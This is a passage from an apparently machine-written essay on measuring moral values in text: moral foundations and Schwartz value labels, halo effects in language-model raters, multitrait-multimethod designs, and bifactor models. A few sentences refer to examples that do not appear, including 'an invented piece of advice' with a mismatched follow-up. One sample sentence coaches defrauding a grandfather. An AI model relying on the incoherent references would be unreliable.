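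A 2023 revision of the theory replaced fairness with two foundations, equality (equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit). According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures*, the scales of the new questionnaire, MFQ-2, correlated strongly with the corresponding old scales in a sample of 1,410 people from the United States, India and Canada. Those correlations don't show that the new scales are distinct from each other. However, women scored higher on equality and men on proportionality, which suggests that the split is real and that a single fairness score would blur this difference.

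The questionnaires are therefore good evidence that people have more than one moral factor, but poor evidence that the number is exactly five. The estimated number depends on the country, the questionnaire items and the statistical model, but two is a plausible minimum, with one factor for concerns about individuals and another for concerns about groups.

### Why documents need not vary as people do

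A factor analysis of a questionnaire describes how people differ. Two items correlate if people who endorse one tend to endorse the other. In a factor analysis of a corpus, the units are documents instead of people, so two attributes correlate if the same documents score high on both. The correlations across documents can differ from those across people, even when the people who answered the questionnaire also wrote the documents.

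For example, Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2020) found that in news coverage, Breitbart stressed loyalty and authority while The Huffington Post stressed care and fairness, which matches the two broad groups in the questionnaires. Suppose that both outlets published the same number of articles and that each article covered only one concern. Suppose also that Breitbart's articles were split evenly between loyalty and authority, while The Huffington Post covered only care and fairness. Loyalty and authority would then correlate perfectly across outlets but at −0.33 across articles, because an article about one is never about the other.

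A respondent also has to answer every item, whereas a writer leaves most values unmentioned, and the subject largely determines which ones come up. In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022), annotators found care in 31% of comments from a relationship-advice forum and authority in 2%. In a forum about Europe, the figures were 4% and 7%. A different mix of forums would change the correlation between care and authority even if people wrote the same way and held the same values.

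### Moral labels on tweets, comments and news

Three large collections show how often the foundations occur together in text. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) describes the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which has 35,108 tweets on seven topics. At least three of 23 trained annotators labelled each tweet, and they marked each foundation in 9% to 20% of cases. The Reddit corpus has 16,123 comments, each labelled by at least three annotators. Trager and colleagues chose half of the comments for their heavily moral vocabulary, but a majority of annotators still classed 63% of the corpus as non-moral.

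The third collection is the news material behind the Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary of Hopp and colleagues. *MoVa* pools the three and reports a phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation applied to yes-or-no labels, for every pair of foundations (sanctity is another name for purity):

| | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
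| Fairness | | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Loyalty | | | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Authority | | | | 0.18 |

The correlations are all positive and small, averaging 0.18. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is about 1.7, so the first component captures roughly 35% of the variance, compared with 20% if the five labels were uncorrelated. The other eigenvalues are all below 1. The division from the questionnaires appears faintly, with correlations averaging 0.21 within the two broad groups and 0.16 between them. A pluralist can point out that a total of the five labels would miss most of their variance, while a defender of one dimension can reply that the only factor worth keeping is a general one.

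Neither should lean on these numbers too heavily, since several features of the labels distort them:

- Annotators often disagree, which pulls correlations toward zero. If each label had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.18 would correspond to 0.36 without the error.
- Rarity limits the correlations, as it did for calls for genocide. By majority vote, purity appears in 2% of Reddit comments and care in 13%. Even if every comment about purity were also about care, phi would be only 0.38.
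- The rule for combining annotators probably pushes the correlations up. *MoVa* counts care in 41% of tweets, twice the rate in individual annotations, so a minority of annotators must often be enough. If one annotator sees care in a tweet and another sees authority, a lenient rule records both, and disagreement looks like co-occurrence.

Pooling the tweets with the Reddit comments is a smaller concern. All five foundations are more common in the tweets, but that difference accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.24 correlation between loyalty and sanctity.

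Hopp and colleagues gave each annotator one foundation per news article and asked them to highlight the passages that reflected it. No annotator scored the same article on two foundations, so one person's overall impression of an article could not directly influence its scores on several foundations. The team used the highlights to calculate five probabilities for each of 3,270 words, one for each foundation. If annotators assigned to care saw the word "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its care score would be 0.8.

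The resulting article scores correlated most strongly with an older dictionary's scores for the same foundations, from 0.16 for betrayal to 0.62 for harm. Profiles also differed by subject. Coverage of killing correlated with care at 0.36, and coverage of legislation correlated with fairness at 0.33. But coverage of terrorism correlated with care, authority and loyalty at similar levels (0.26, 0.31 and 0.29). The foundations are therefore distinguishable in news text, although one event can involve several of them.

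Experiments with classifiers give mixed evidence on how much information the labels share. Trager and colleagues trained the language model BERT on the Reddit labels, and it did slightly worse on every foundation when it learned them together rather than separately. In *MoVa*, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini did much better when it judged all five at once. On the Reddit comments, its F1 for authority (a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms) rose from 0.21 to 0.43. Judging one foundation at a time, but with the model's labels for the other four in the prompt, brought similar gains. A language model evidently uses its judgment of one value when it scores another, which improves accuracy but makes it harder to count the dimensions.

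### Schwartz's values in arguments and sentences

Schwartz's values don't co-occur in text in a way that follows the circle very well. *MoVa* also correlated value labels on 5,270 arguments, each of which could have several values. The largest correlation, 0.32, was between the neighbors hedonism and stimulation. The second largest, 0.21, was between security and self-direction, which lie on opposite sides of the circle. Self-direction and conformity, another conflicting pair, correlated at 0.16, more than the neighbors conformity and tradition, at 0.12.

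This isn't surprising for labels that record only whether a value is present. People argue about surveillance or school uniforms because freedom conflicts with safety or order, so they mention both values. The labels therefore don't refute the circle as a theory of motives, but a developer can't assume that scores for opposite values will be negatively correlated.

The ValueEval'24 data have a different problem. They are about 74,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, labeled for 19 values from a finer version of the circle. *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports that about half of the sentences express at least one value, and that those sentences average only 1.13 values each. If the 19 values were equally common, the average correlation between two labels among these sentences would be about −0.05, close to the lowest possible average for 19 labels,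 −0.056. A factor analysis of such labels would find almost no general factor, but only because a sentence is usually too short to express two values.

*Human Values in a Single Sentence* found it easier to detect whether a sentence expressed any value than to identify which of 19 values it expressed. A classifier reached an F1 of 0.73 on the first task, while the best system for the second averaged 0.33 across the values. Part of the gap is due to rare values such as humility, which appears in 0.24% of sentences.

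If the circle described how values appear in text, using it should improve a classifier. Yeste and Rosso tested this in two ways. First, they penalized a model during training for assigning probability to values far around the circle from the correct ones. The results were no better than with the 19 values in random order. Then they kept the trained model fixed and changed the rule for choosing its final labels. They scored each candidate set of labels by the model's evidence for it, adding a bonus for values within two steps of each other and subtracting a penalty for values at least eight steps apart.

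This second method changed the predicted labels for 2.45% of the test sentences. The average F1 over the 19 values rose from 0.2934 to 0.2943, which is not a significant difference. A measure of agreement between the predicted labels and the circle improved from 0.563 to 0.548 (lower is better), and it hardly changed when the values were ordered randomly or by actual co-occurrence. But that measure is based on distances on the circle, and the method was tuned to lower it. The labels became more consistent with Schwartz's theory without becoming more accurate. Sentences also averaged only 1.13 values, so there was little co-occurrence for any method to exploit.

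The circle's four broader regions were not much more useful. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026), the same two researchers had a classifier first predict broad categories and then choose only among the values inside them. This did not consistently improve results, because a mistake at the first step ruled out the right answer at the second.

The best support for Schwartz's circle of values comes from the errors language models make when labeling text. Chetvergov and colleagues gave models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values, and asked for the main value in each. The 20 models that produced usable answers were right 68% of the time. Of their 6,153 wrong answers, 50.9% were neighbors of the correct value, compared with 24.4% expected from the models' general preferences for certain labels. Another 6.4% were the opposite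 value, compared with 10.8% expected. Models evidently treat neighboring values as similar in meaning, as Schwartz's theory implies.

Two values can be similar in meaning without being correlated across documents, and the task hid any second value because it allowed only one correct answer per text. The researchers had also kept only texts on which two other models agreed, which favors clear cases. Models labeled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labeled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. A rater with this bias would label a demand for equal access as kindness, so its care scores would rise with fairness even in texts that contain only fairness.

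### Mentioning a value and upholding it

Most of the evidence from text so far concerns presence, but a developer who filters a corpus usually cares whether the text upholds a value. Here is an invented piece of advice:

On this view, a text has several distinct values, and it can rate high on one and low on another. Consider the passage "Tell your grandfather the form is for his library card. Once he signs, the house is yours, and your sister will never find out." It is clear and grammatical, but it encourages the reader to defraud a relative. It would therefore rate high on clarity and low on harmlessness. Averaging the two ratings could give it the same score as a harmless text that is badly written.

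| | Care | Fairness | Honesty | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the value present? (0 or 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Does the text uphold it? (−5 to +5) | −3 | −4 | −5 | −4 |

An annotator who marks only the most obvious concerns would probably pick honesty and fairness, which gives a mixed profile. A rater who must judge how well the text upholds each of the four values would rate it poorly on all of them.

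This can matter a lot across a corpus. Suppose half of all documents uphold every value they touch, the other half violate every value they touch, and each document touches each value with probability m, independently of the others. Presence labels for any two values then have zero correlation, so an analyst would conclude that the values are unrelated. If each value is instead scored +1 when the document upholds it, −1 when the document violates it and 0 when it doesn't come up, the correlation between any two values is m, or 0.2 if each value appears in a fifth of documents. If the rater also infers scores for values that the document never raises, as with the grandfather's autonomy, the correlation moves toward 1.

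Real documents are less uniform than those in this example, and enough texts like the kind lie from the first section would lower the correlation again. The example shows only that presence labels can be weakly correlated even when ratings of good and bad share a strong general factor.

*Directed Social Regard* (2026) offers some evidence of such a factor in the Twitter corpus. Its classifier detects passages that advocate or oppose a person or thing, portray it as helpful or harmful, or portray it as aided or victimized. Tweets with any of the five virtue labels had more of the positive kinds of passage and fewer of the negative kinds, while tweets with any of the five vice labels showed the reverse. When the labels separate virtues from vices, then, care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity fall on one side and their violations on the other.

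This is a problem for the pluralist, but the dimension may reflect tone. A tweet that condemns police brutality would get the label "harm" and contain plenty of opposition, yet it upholds care. Hopp and colleagues' dictionary has the same ambiguity, because it uses the sentiment of a passage to separate vice from virtue. A filter that treated this dimension as moral quality would drop a lot of moral criticism, including most protests against injustice. A rubric has to explicitly score the writer's stance, not how pleasant the described events are.

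Datasets that record a text's stance on several values are hard to find. One set in *MoVa* has 4,472 texts with labels for support, opposition or irrelevance, but each label concerns a single target value, so the set can't be used to correlate two values. The ValueEval'24 annotators did record whether each value was attained or constrained, but Yeste and Rosso merged the two labels because they were studying whether a value was present. Across the three parts of the corpus, 4,417 sentences express more than one value. Counting how often the values in these sentences share a direction would be an easy first test for a good-to-bad dimension. However, "constrained" has the same weakness as the vice labels, because a writer may be defending a value that somebody else has violated.

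## The view that the rater produces the single factor

A general factor in a set of ratings may come from the halo effect rather than from the documents. If a page makes a good first impression, a rater may give it high scores for all four values without looking for each one separately. A factor analysis of those scores will then show a general factor that isn't in the text.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this error in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique, leadership and character correlated too strongly, and too evenly, to be accurate. Halo is hard to measure because good qualities can also go together in reality. Only the part of a correlation that exceeds the true one counts as halo, and nobody observes the true correlation directly. For example, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports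 that in HelpSteer2, a collection of rated chatbot replies, human labels for correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.94. Some of that is probably halo, but a wrong reply is rarely helpful, so even a careful rater would often give similar scores for both.

### How halo can arise in a language model

What a language model has already written in an answer influences what it writes next. If a prompt requests four scores in one answer, the model has already written its care score when it produces its honesty score. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate news summaries this way on coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. A well-organized summary can easily get the facts wrong, so most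 of the 0.979 correlation must come from the rater.

They also moved coherence to different places in the list, this time with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its rank correlation with the experts' coherence scores was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.359 when it came third and 0.368 when it came last. Earlier scores evidently interfere slightly with later ones. Neither result shows how strongly the attributes would have correlated if each had been scored in a separate answer.

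Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether an earlier score shifts a later one towards it. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included a note that the text was a revision and that an earlier version had received a certain score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings with the note, by as much as 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a follow-up test, a warning to disregard the note didn't reduce the effect.

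This is weaker evidence for halo than it seems. The random number stood for an overall score, not a score on another attribute. In the models that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined more closely, the presence of the note also mattered much more than the number in it. Halo requires the second score to rise and fall with the first, but a note that lowers every document's rating by the same amount leaves the correlations unchanged.

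A model can also confuse attributes, even when it scores them one at a time. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) altered texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a single quality, and concluded that language models mix up the criteria. Similar wording probably contributes to this. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a model's verdicts on similarly worded criteria remained linked after the analysis accounted for overall quality. Among the most similar pairs, the share with such a link was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points higher than expected by chance.

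The remedy depends on why the rater produces a single factor. Requesting each score in a separate call, with no memory of the others, prevents the model from anchoring on earlier scores. It doesn't help if the model treats honesty and care as nearly the same thing, or if the same overall impression of the page affects its score in every call.

### Five attributes that moved together

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) report in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* that five attributes appear to collapse into one. They studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests in which a language model, the rater, compares each tested model's reply with a reply from a fixed baseline model. In a single answer, the rater judges which reply is better on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gives an overall verdict, all on a five-point scale. The four raters were GPT-4o-mini,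 GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. In the basic setting, the rank correlations between attributes, averaged over the four raters, were above 0.93 for most pairs.

The raters had instructions not to mix the criteria, but the definitions overlap. According to the definitions, short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, and correctness also includes following any instructions about style. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the rubric.

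A bigger problem is that Feuer and colleagues don't state whether each data point in the correlations is a single judgment of one reply or one tested model's average over all 500 requests. Averaging can greatly inflate the correlations. Suppose differences between the tested models account for a fifth of the variance in every attribute, and a model that is better on one attribute is equally better on the others. The other four fifths varies from reply to reply and is unrelated across attributes. Single judgments of two attributes then correlate at 0.20. Averaging over 500 requests shrinks the unrelated part from 0.8 to 0.0016, so the correlation becomes 0.2 / 0.2016, or 0.99. The basic setting would be especially prone to this inflation because its tested models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4.

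Feuer and colleagues also tested how well the five attribute scores predict the overall verdict, using a regression that allowed for squares and products of the scores. The share of variance it left unexplained was large for most raters:

| Rater | Overall verdict not explained by the five attributes |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
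| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These figures fit badly with a simple halo effect. If one overall impression drove all five scores, the scores should predict the overall verdict well. For any pair of attributes whose correlation averages 0.93 over the four raters, the correlation for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning must be at least 0.72. If its single judgments were correlated this strongly, DeepSeek would have given fairly similar scores on most attributes and then an almost unrelated verdict. It is more plausible that its single scores were noisy and that the high correlations appeared once the noise had averaged out.

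Aggregation has a similar effect elsewhere in the same study. For GPT-4o-mini, the attributes explain 70% of the variance in single verdicts with a linear formula, but 99.8% of the variance in the benchmark's final ranking scores, though a regression with five attributes and about a dozen models would fit quite well in any case. Zhu (2026) notes in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that Feuer and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha with the questions as items. That calculation needs one row per tested model, which makes it more likely that the correlations also used models as rows.

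None of this proves that the correlations are averages. But if they are, a value of 0.93 mostly means that better models write better replies in several respects. It wouldn't show that the raters failed to tell the attributes apart.

### Moral value in ratings of grammar and price

Researchers who don't know the true correlation between two qualities can write texts in which the two vary independently. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, did this with morality and grammar. They started with 17 sentences about actions, ranging from selling counterfeit cancer medication to donating a kidney to a stranger, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Morality and grammar are unrelated by design in the resulting 68 sentences, and human ratings of the two correlated at only 0.05.

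Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of the same sentences correlated at 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to +10, it gave −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages. Other open models showed similar correlations, including Gemma 3 27B (0.40) and Qwen2.5 72B (0.39), with no clear effect of model size.

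Moral value influenced the models' other ratings, but the reverse didn't happen. Qwen2.5 7B's morality ratings correlated at 0.97 with human morality ratings and at about 0.05 with human grammar ratings, while its grammar ratings correlated at 0.43 with human morality ratings. The researchers also placed an irrelevant object in each scene, such as a cheap or an expensive watch, and had the models rate economic value. Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings correlated at 0.73 with morality and at only 0.24 with the actual prices.

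Immoral acts and ungrammatical sentences are both unusual, so the model might have been giving lower scores to anything unexpected. To test this, Cho and colleagues selected sentences that were equally predictable to the model at each level of grammar, and the correlation remained at 0.40. Instruction training doesn't seem to be the cause either, since the internal activations of models with only pretraining showed the same overlap. The researchers suspect the overlap comes from pretraining text, where people use words such as "good" for deeds, meals and sentences alike.

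The researchers then located a direction for morality in each model's activations by subtracting the average activation for 48 harmful acts from the average for 48 virtuous ones. While the model rated other qualities, they reversed the part of its activations along that direction. They call this directional ablation, although ordinary ablation removes the component instead of reversing it. They had tried removing it, but the results were unreliable. The reversal showed that moral information was causing the errors. Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings moved closer to the human ones, and the correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer.

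The repair would be harder to use for document value scores. A value filter relies on moral ratings, and reversing the morality direction also lowered the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. Someone would have to find separate directions for care and honesty, which may not exist in a model that does not separate them.

The human raters also had an easier test, because different people rated morality and grammar, so no single person's impression could link the two sets of ratings. A person who rated both might also have let one influence the other, but the sentences' design makes the models' correlation of 0.46 an error either way. Large closed models did not show the effect, but some smaller commercial models did when rating price. GPT-5.4 Nano's price ratings correlated with morality at 0.46, while its grammar ratings were nearly unaffected.

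Cho and colleagues didn't test leakage between two moral values, which is the kind that matters for a value profile, but their method would suit such a test. A researcher could write each message as a kind truth, a kind lie, a cruel truth and a cruel lie, so that care and honesty are unrelated across the set. Any correlation between a model's two scores would then come from the model. People would need to check the design first, because some readers think no lie is caring.

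### Halo in essay scores

The best evidence against a large halo comes from a study of student essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. Each model scored each essay three times on the exam's five competencies. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

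The measure of halo came from a many-facet Rasch model like the one behind the hate speech scale, but this one estimates an essay's overall quality instead of a comment's hatefulness. The model's prediction errors for the five competencies should be roughly unrelated if raters judge each one separately, but they correlate when a rater likes a particular essay and scores it above the prediction on all five. The errors' average correlation was 0.26 across the 12 models, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49.

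The pre-registered comparison used trained human raters of English essays, whose average was 0.148. The models exceeded it by more than the required margin of 0.10, but only just, and the essays, language and rubric were all different. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the models score two sets of English essays on the same traits as the human raters:

| | Models, range | Models, median | Two human raters |
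|---|---|---|---|
| Essay set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Essay set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone human on either set, so the original result reversed direction. Sunkavalli added this comparison after seeing the first result, labels it exploratory and considers the question unresolved.

That caution seems right, because the measure depends heavily on which other raters are in the analysis. When Sunkavalli analyzed the human raters without the models, their halo was 0.00–0.26 instead of 0.36–0.59. This is probably because the joint analysis estimates each essay's overall quality from the scores of 11 models and only two people. If a person disagrees with the models about an essay, that person's scores differ from the predicted scores in the same direction on every trait, which counts as halo even if the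 person is right. The measure also misses any halo that all the models share. If every model overrates an essay because its prose is smooth, the estimate of the essay's quality is also too high, which leaves no error to correlate.

In another exploratory analysis, Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models rescore 125 of the Portuguese essays with a separate call for each competency. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell in five of the six models. So about half of this kind of halo came from producing the scores together.

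Feuer and colleagues seem to disagree, concluding that scoring everything at once didn't cause the collapse. When they had raters judge correctness, conciseness and style in isolation, the scores changed a lot but the ranking of the tested models stayed largely the same. But a ranking of models is too coarse to support that conclusion. A rater's mistaken impressions of individual replies mostly average out over 500 requests, so halo in single judgments can halve without changing the order of the models. Both findings can be true, but only the essay study measured the link between scores on the same text, which is what matters for a profile.

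Separate calls are also affordable. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, judging one criterion at a time cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as judging a whole rubric at once, depending on the model. Separate calls may lose the accuracy that GPT-4o-mini gained in *MoVa* by judging all five moral foundations together, but a developer who wants to count dimensions should probably accept that loss.

### Separating the text from the rater

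Scores from one rater with one prompt can't show whether a general factor comes from the text. Zhu explains that when a rater repeats the same error across several checklist items for one text, no statistic calculated from those scores alone can distinguish the error from a property of the text. The analyst needs either correct answers to compare with or more than one rater.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published a design for the second option, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. It requires at least two traits and at least two ways of measuring each. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applies it to two personality questionnaires given to the same models. Extraversion scores on the two questionnaires should correlate strongly with each other and much less with agreeableness scores. For documents, the traits are attributes and the methods are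 raters.

Suppose that two raters score documents for care and honesty. In every score, the document's true level of the attribute contributes 0.5 of the variance, the rater's overall impression of the document contributes 0.3, and random error contributes 0.2. The true levels of care and honesty correlate at 0.4. Each rater's impression affects both attributes equally and is unrelated to the other rater's impression. The design gives four kinds of correlation:

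| | Same attribute | Different attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.50 |
| Different raters | 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |

A single rater's scores for care and honesty correlate at 0.50. The correlation falls to 0.20 when the care scores come from one rater and the honesty scores from the other, and the difference of 0.30 is the halo. The 0.20 is lower than the true correlation because both sets of scores contain halo and error. To correct for that, the analyst divides 0.20 by the correlation between the two raters' scores for the same attribute, which is also 0.50, and gets the true correlation of 0.40.

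Halo can also produce a general factor when the attributes' true levels are unrelated. With four such attributes, one rater's scores would still correlate at 0.30 for every pair. The eigenvalues would be 1.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, so the rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 would keep a single factor, which would reflect only the rater's impressions.

Fixed thresholds can also mislead in this design. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* counts a trait as distinct if the correlation between matching scales exceeds their correlations with other traits by more than 0.40 on average. In the example, the difference is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, so care and honesty would fail this test, even though their true levels share only 16% of their variance.

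The calculation takes little work once several raters have scored the same texts on the same attributes. The essay scores Sunkavalli has released would allow it for writing quality, and the ratings Sachdeva and Boudol collected from nine language models would allow it for hate speech.

### When raters share their biases

The example assumes that the two raters' impressions are unrelated. If both raters are language models, this is doubtful, because they learned from much of the same text and may be impressed by the same things. The table shows how the results change as their impressions become more alike:

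| Correlation between the raters' impressions | Different raters, same attribute | Different raters, different attributes | Estimated correlation of care and honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

In the last row, care and honesty correlate at 0.50 whether the scores come from one model or two, so the analyst would conclude that there is no halo. The two models' scores also agree more than before, which looks like proof of quality.

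Rao and Callison-Burch provide strong evidence that models share errors. They compared language models with "decision models", which resemble classifiers and return probabilities over a fixed set of answers. The items came from seven benchmarks with human labels and included essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. On all seven sets with graded scales, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. They then took the 12 most confident errors that Jev, one of the decision models, made on each set. Three language models from different companies repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies did so in 95%.

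Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. On the sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The models also were not given the instructions that the human raters followed. But the multitrait-multimethod design requires raters with independent biases, and a shared reading of the rubric violates that requirement even if the reading is reasonable.

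Shared errors don't always make attributes look alike. If two models both take respect for autonomy to mean political liberty, their autonomy scores will agree more, but the mistake won't link autonomy to care. In the example, if half of the random error for each attribute were common to both raters, the correlation for the same attribute would rise from 0.50 to 0.60 and the estimate would fall from 0.40 to 0.33. Rao and Callison-Burch measured shared errors on one criterion at a time, so their results show that models are not independent raters but don't show the direction of the bias.

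The obvious protection is to include human raters. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main standard because language models that rate other models' text may have correlated biases. *Stable Personas* (2026) warns that agreement among three language models doesn't show that they measure the right thing, so it also compares their ratings with those of human experts. The models' agreement with the experts was 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but this estimate came from 20 texts and had a 95% interval of 0.57 to 0.99.

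The essay scores suggest that human raters show halo too. This does little harm to a comparison of human and model scores as long as the halo in each comes from different features of a text. If fluent prose raises both human and model scores across attributes, the comparison will still make the attributes look more similar than they are.

### A narrow sample of documents

The choice of documents can distort the test even with ideal raters, because correlations depend on how much the documents differ. If the documents are nearly alike in care, most of the variation in their care scores comes from halo and error. Psychometricians call this limited variation among documents range restriction.

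Zhu shows that Cronbach's alpha can depend heavily on how much the answers vary in quality, even when the rater's accuracy stays the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. Zhu then simulated sets of answers with that error rate and calculated a version of alpha for yes-or-no items. Alpha was 0.01 when all the answers were equally likely to satisfy each item, and 0.68 when they ranged from very poor to very good. A simulated rater with 20% errors on a varied set got about the same alpha as one with 10% errors on a narrower set (0.46 and 0.45).

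In the example of care and honesty, suppose that halo and error stay the same while the true variance of each attribute halves or doubles:

| Documents | Same rater, different attributes | Different raters, same attribute | Different raters, different attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (true variance 0.25) | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Original (true variance 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Varied (true variance 1.00) | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

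The raters look competent on the varied sample. In the narrow sample, however, one rater's care scores correlate more with the same rater's honesty scores than with another rater's care scores. From the narrow sample alone, an analyst might conclude that these raters can hardly distinguish the two attributes.

Dividing the last column by the one before it still gives 0.40 in every row, but only because the example keeps the true correlation fixed. Selection often changes the true correlation too. Suppose a developer studies only documents close to a filter's cutoff, where the total scores are nearly equal. A document that scores higher on care than its neighbors must score lower on something else. If four attributes have equal variances and their total is exactly constant, their correlations must average −0.33, whatever they were in the full corpus. Blank documents have the opposite effect.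 In the earlier example, they raised the correlations from zero to 0.88.

Most web corpora pass through quality and safety filters before anyone rates them for values. A test of halo should therefore include unfiltered pages, and researchers should report the spread of each attribute's scores alongside the correlations.

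## When separate scores add information to a total

A team that has dealt with halo may still find a strong general factor in its value ratings. Each attribute can also have reliable variation of its own, so a total score may not be enough. Psychometricians have two ways to judge whether that variation is large enough to use. One splits up the variance of the scores, and the other compares how well a separate score and the total each predict the attribute's true level.

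### The bifactor model

Suppose that a rubric asks several questions about each attribute. In a bifactor model, the answer to an honesty question depends on two factors and error:

item = a × G + b × S + error

G is the general factor, which affects every item in the rubric. S is a specific factor that affects only the honesty items, and a and b are an item's loadings on G and S. Care items share G but have their own S. In the standard version all the factors are uncorrelated, so an item's variance is a² + b² + error variance. Separating S from error requires several items per attribute.

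Take four attributes with three items each, and let every general loading be 0.6 and every specific loading 0.5. An item with a variance of 1 then has 0.36 from the general factor, 0.25 from its specific factor and 0.39 from error. In the sum of all 12 items, the general factor contributes (12 × 0.6)², or 51.84, to the variance. Each specific factor contributes (3 × 0.5)², which makes 9 for all four, and error contributes 12 × 0.39, or 4.68. The same arithmetic works for the three items of one attribute:

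| Share of variance (rounded) | General factor | Specific factors | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 12 items | 79% | 14% | 7% |
| One attribute's 3 items | 49% | 34% | 18% |

The total mostly measures the general factor, but a third of the variance in each attribute score is specific to that attribute. The four specific factors are unrelated, so they partly cancel in the total.

*Multidimensionality and Structural Coefficient Bias in Structural Equation Modeling* (Reise, Scheines and colleagues, 2013) uses two indices to describe such cases. *Omega hierarchical* is the share of the total score's variance that comes from the general factor, here 0.79. *Explained common variance* leaves out error and is the proportion of the items' shared variance that comes from the general factor. It equals the sum of the squared general loadings divided by the sum of all squared loadings, here 0.36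 / 0.61 = 0.59.

The two can diverge a lot. With twelve attributes instead of four and the same loadings, omega hierarchical rises to 0.92, while explained common variance stays at 0.59 and each attribute score is still 34% specific. Reise and colleagues warn that, for this reason, omega hierarchical can be very high even when the data are clearly multidimensional. A common rule of thumb therefore treats a scale as essentially one-dimensional only if omega hierarchical is at least 0.80 and explained common variance is at least 0.70. *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* applies this rule as a heuristic.

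Counting eigenvalues can miss the specific factors entirely. If the team sums each attribute's items and analyzes only the four attribute scores, every pair correlates at 0.49. The first eigenvalue is 2.5 and the other three are 0.5, so the rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 keeps only one. If the team analyzes the 12 items separately, the eigenvalues are 5.5, three of 1.1 and eight of 0.4, and the same rule keeps four factors.

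In real data, some separate scores can add much more information than others. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted a bifactor model to the answers of more than 4,000 language models on six benchmarks. The general factor had a reliability of 0.85. The specific factors for instruction following and mathematics reached 0.68 and 0.62, but the other four were between 0.25 and 0.29, so those four benchmarks apparently added little beyond the general factor. These are scores of models, not documents, but a value rubric could easily give a similar result, with a usable honesty score and a nearly redundant fairness score.

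### Haberman's test

The statistician Shelby Haberman designed a test that can show whether 34% is enough, which the variance split doesn't show. He designed it for exam subscores, which are scores on one part of an exam, such as its algebra questions. Under the rule in *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008), a separate score should be reported only if it predicts its own true value, meaning the score without measurement error, with a lower mean squared error than the total does.

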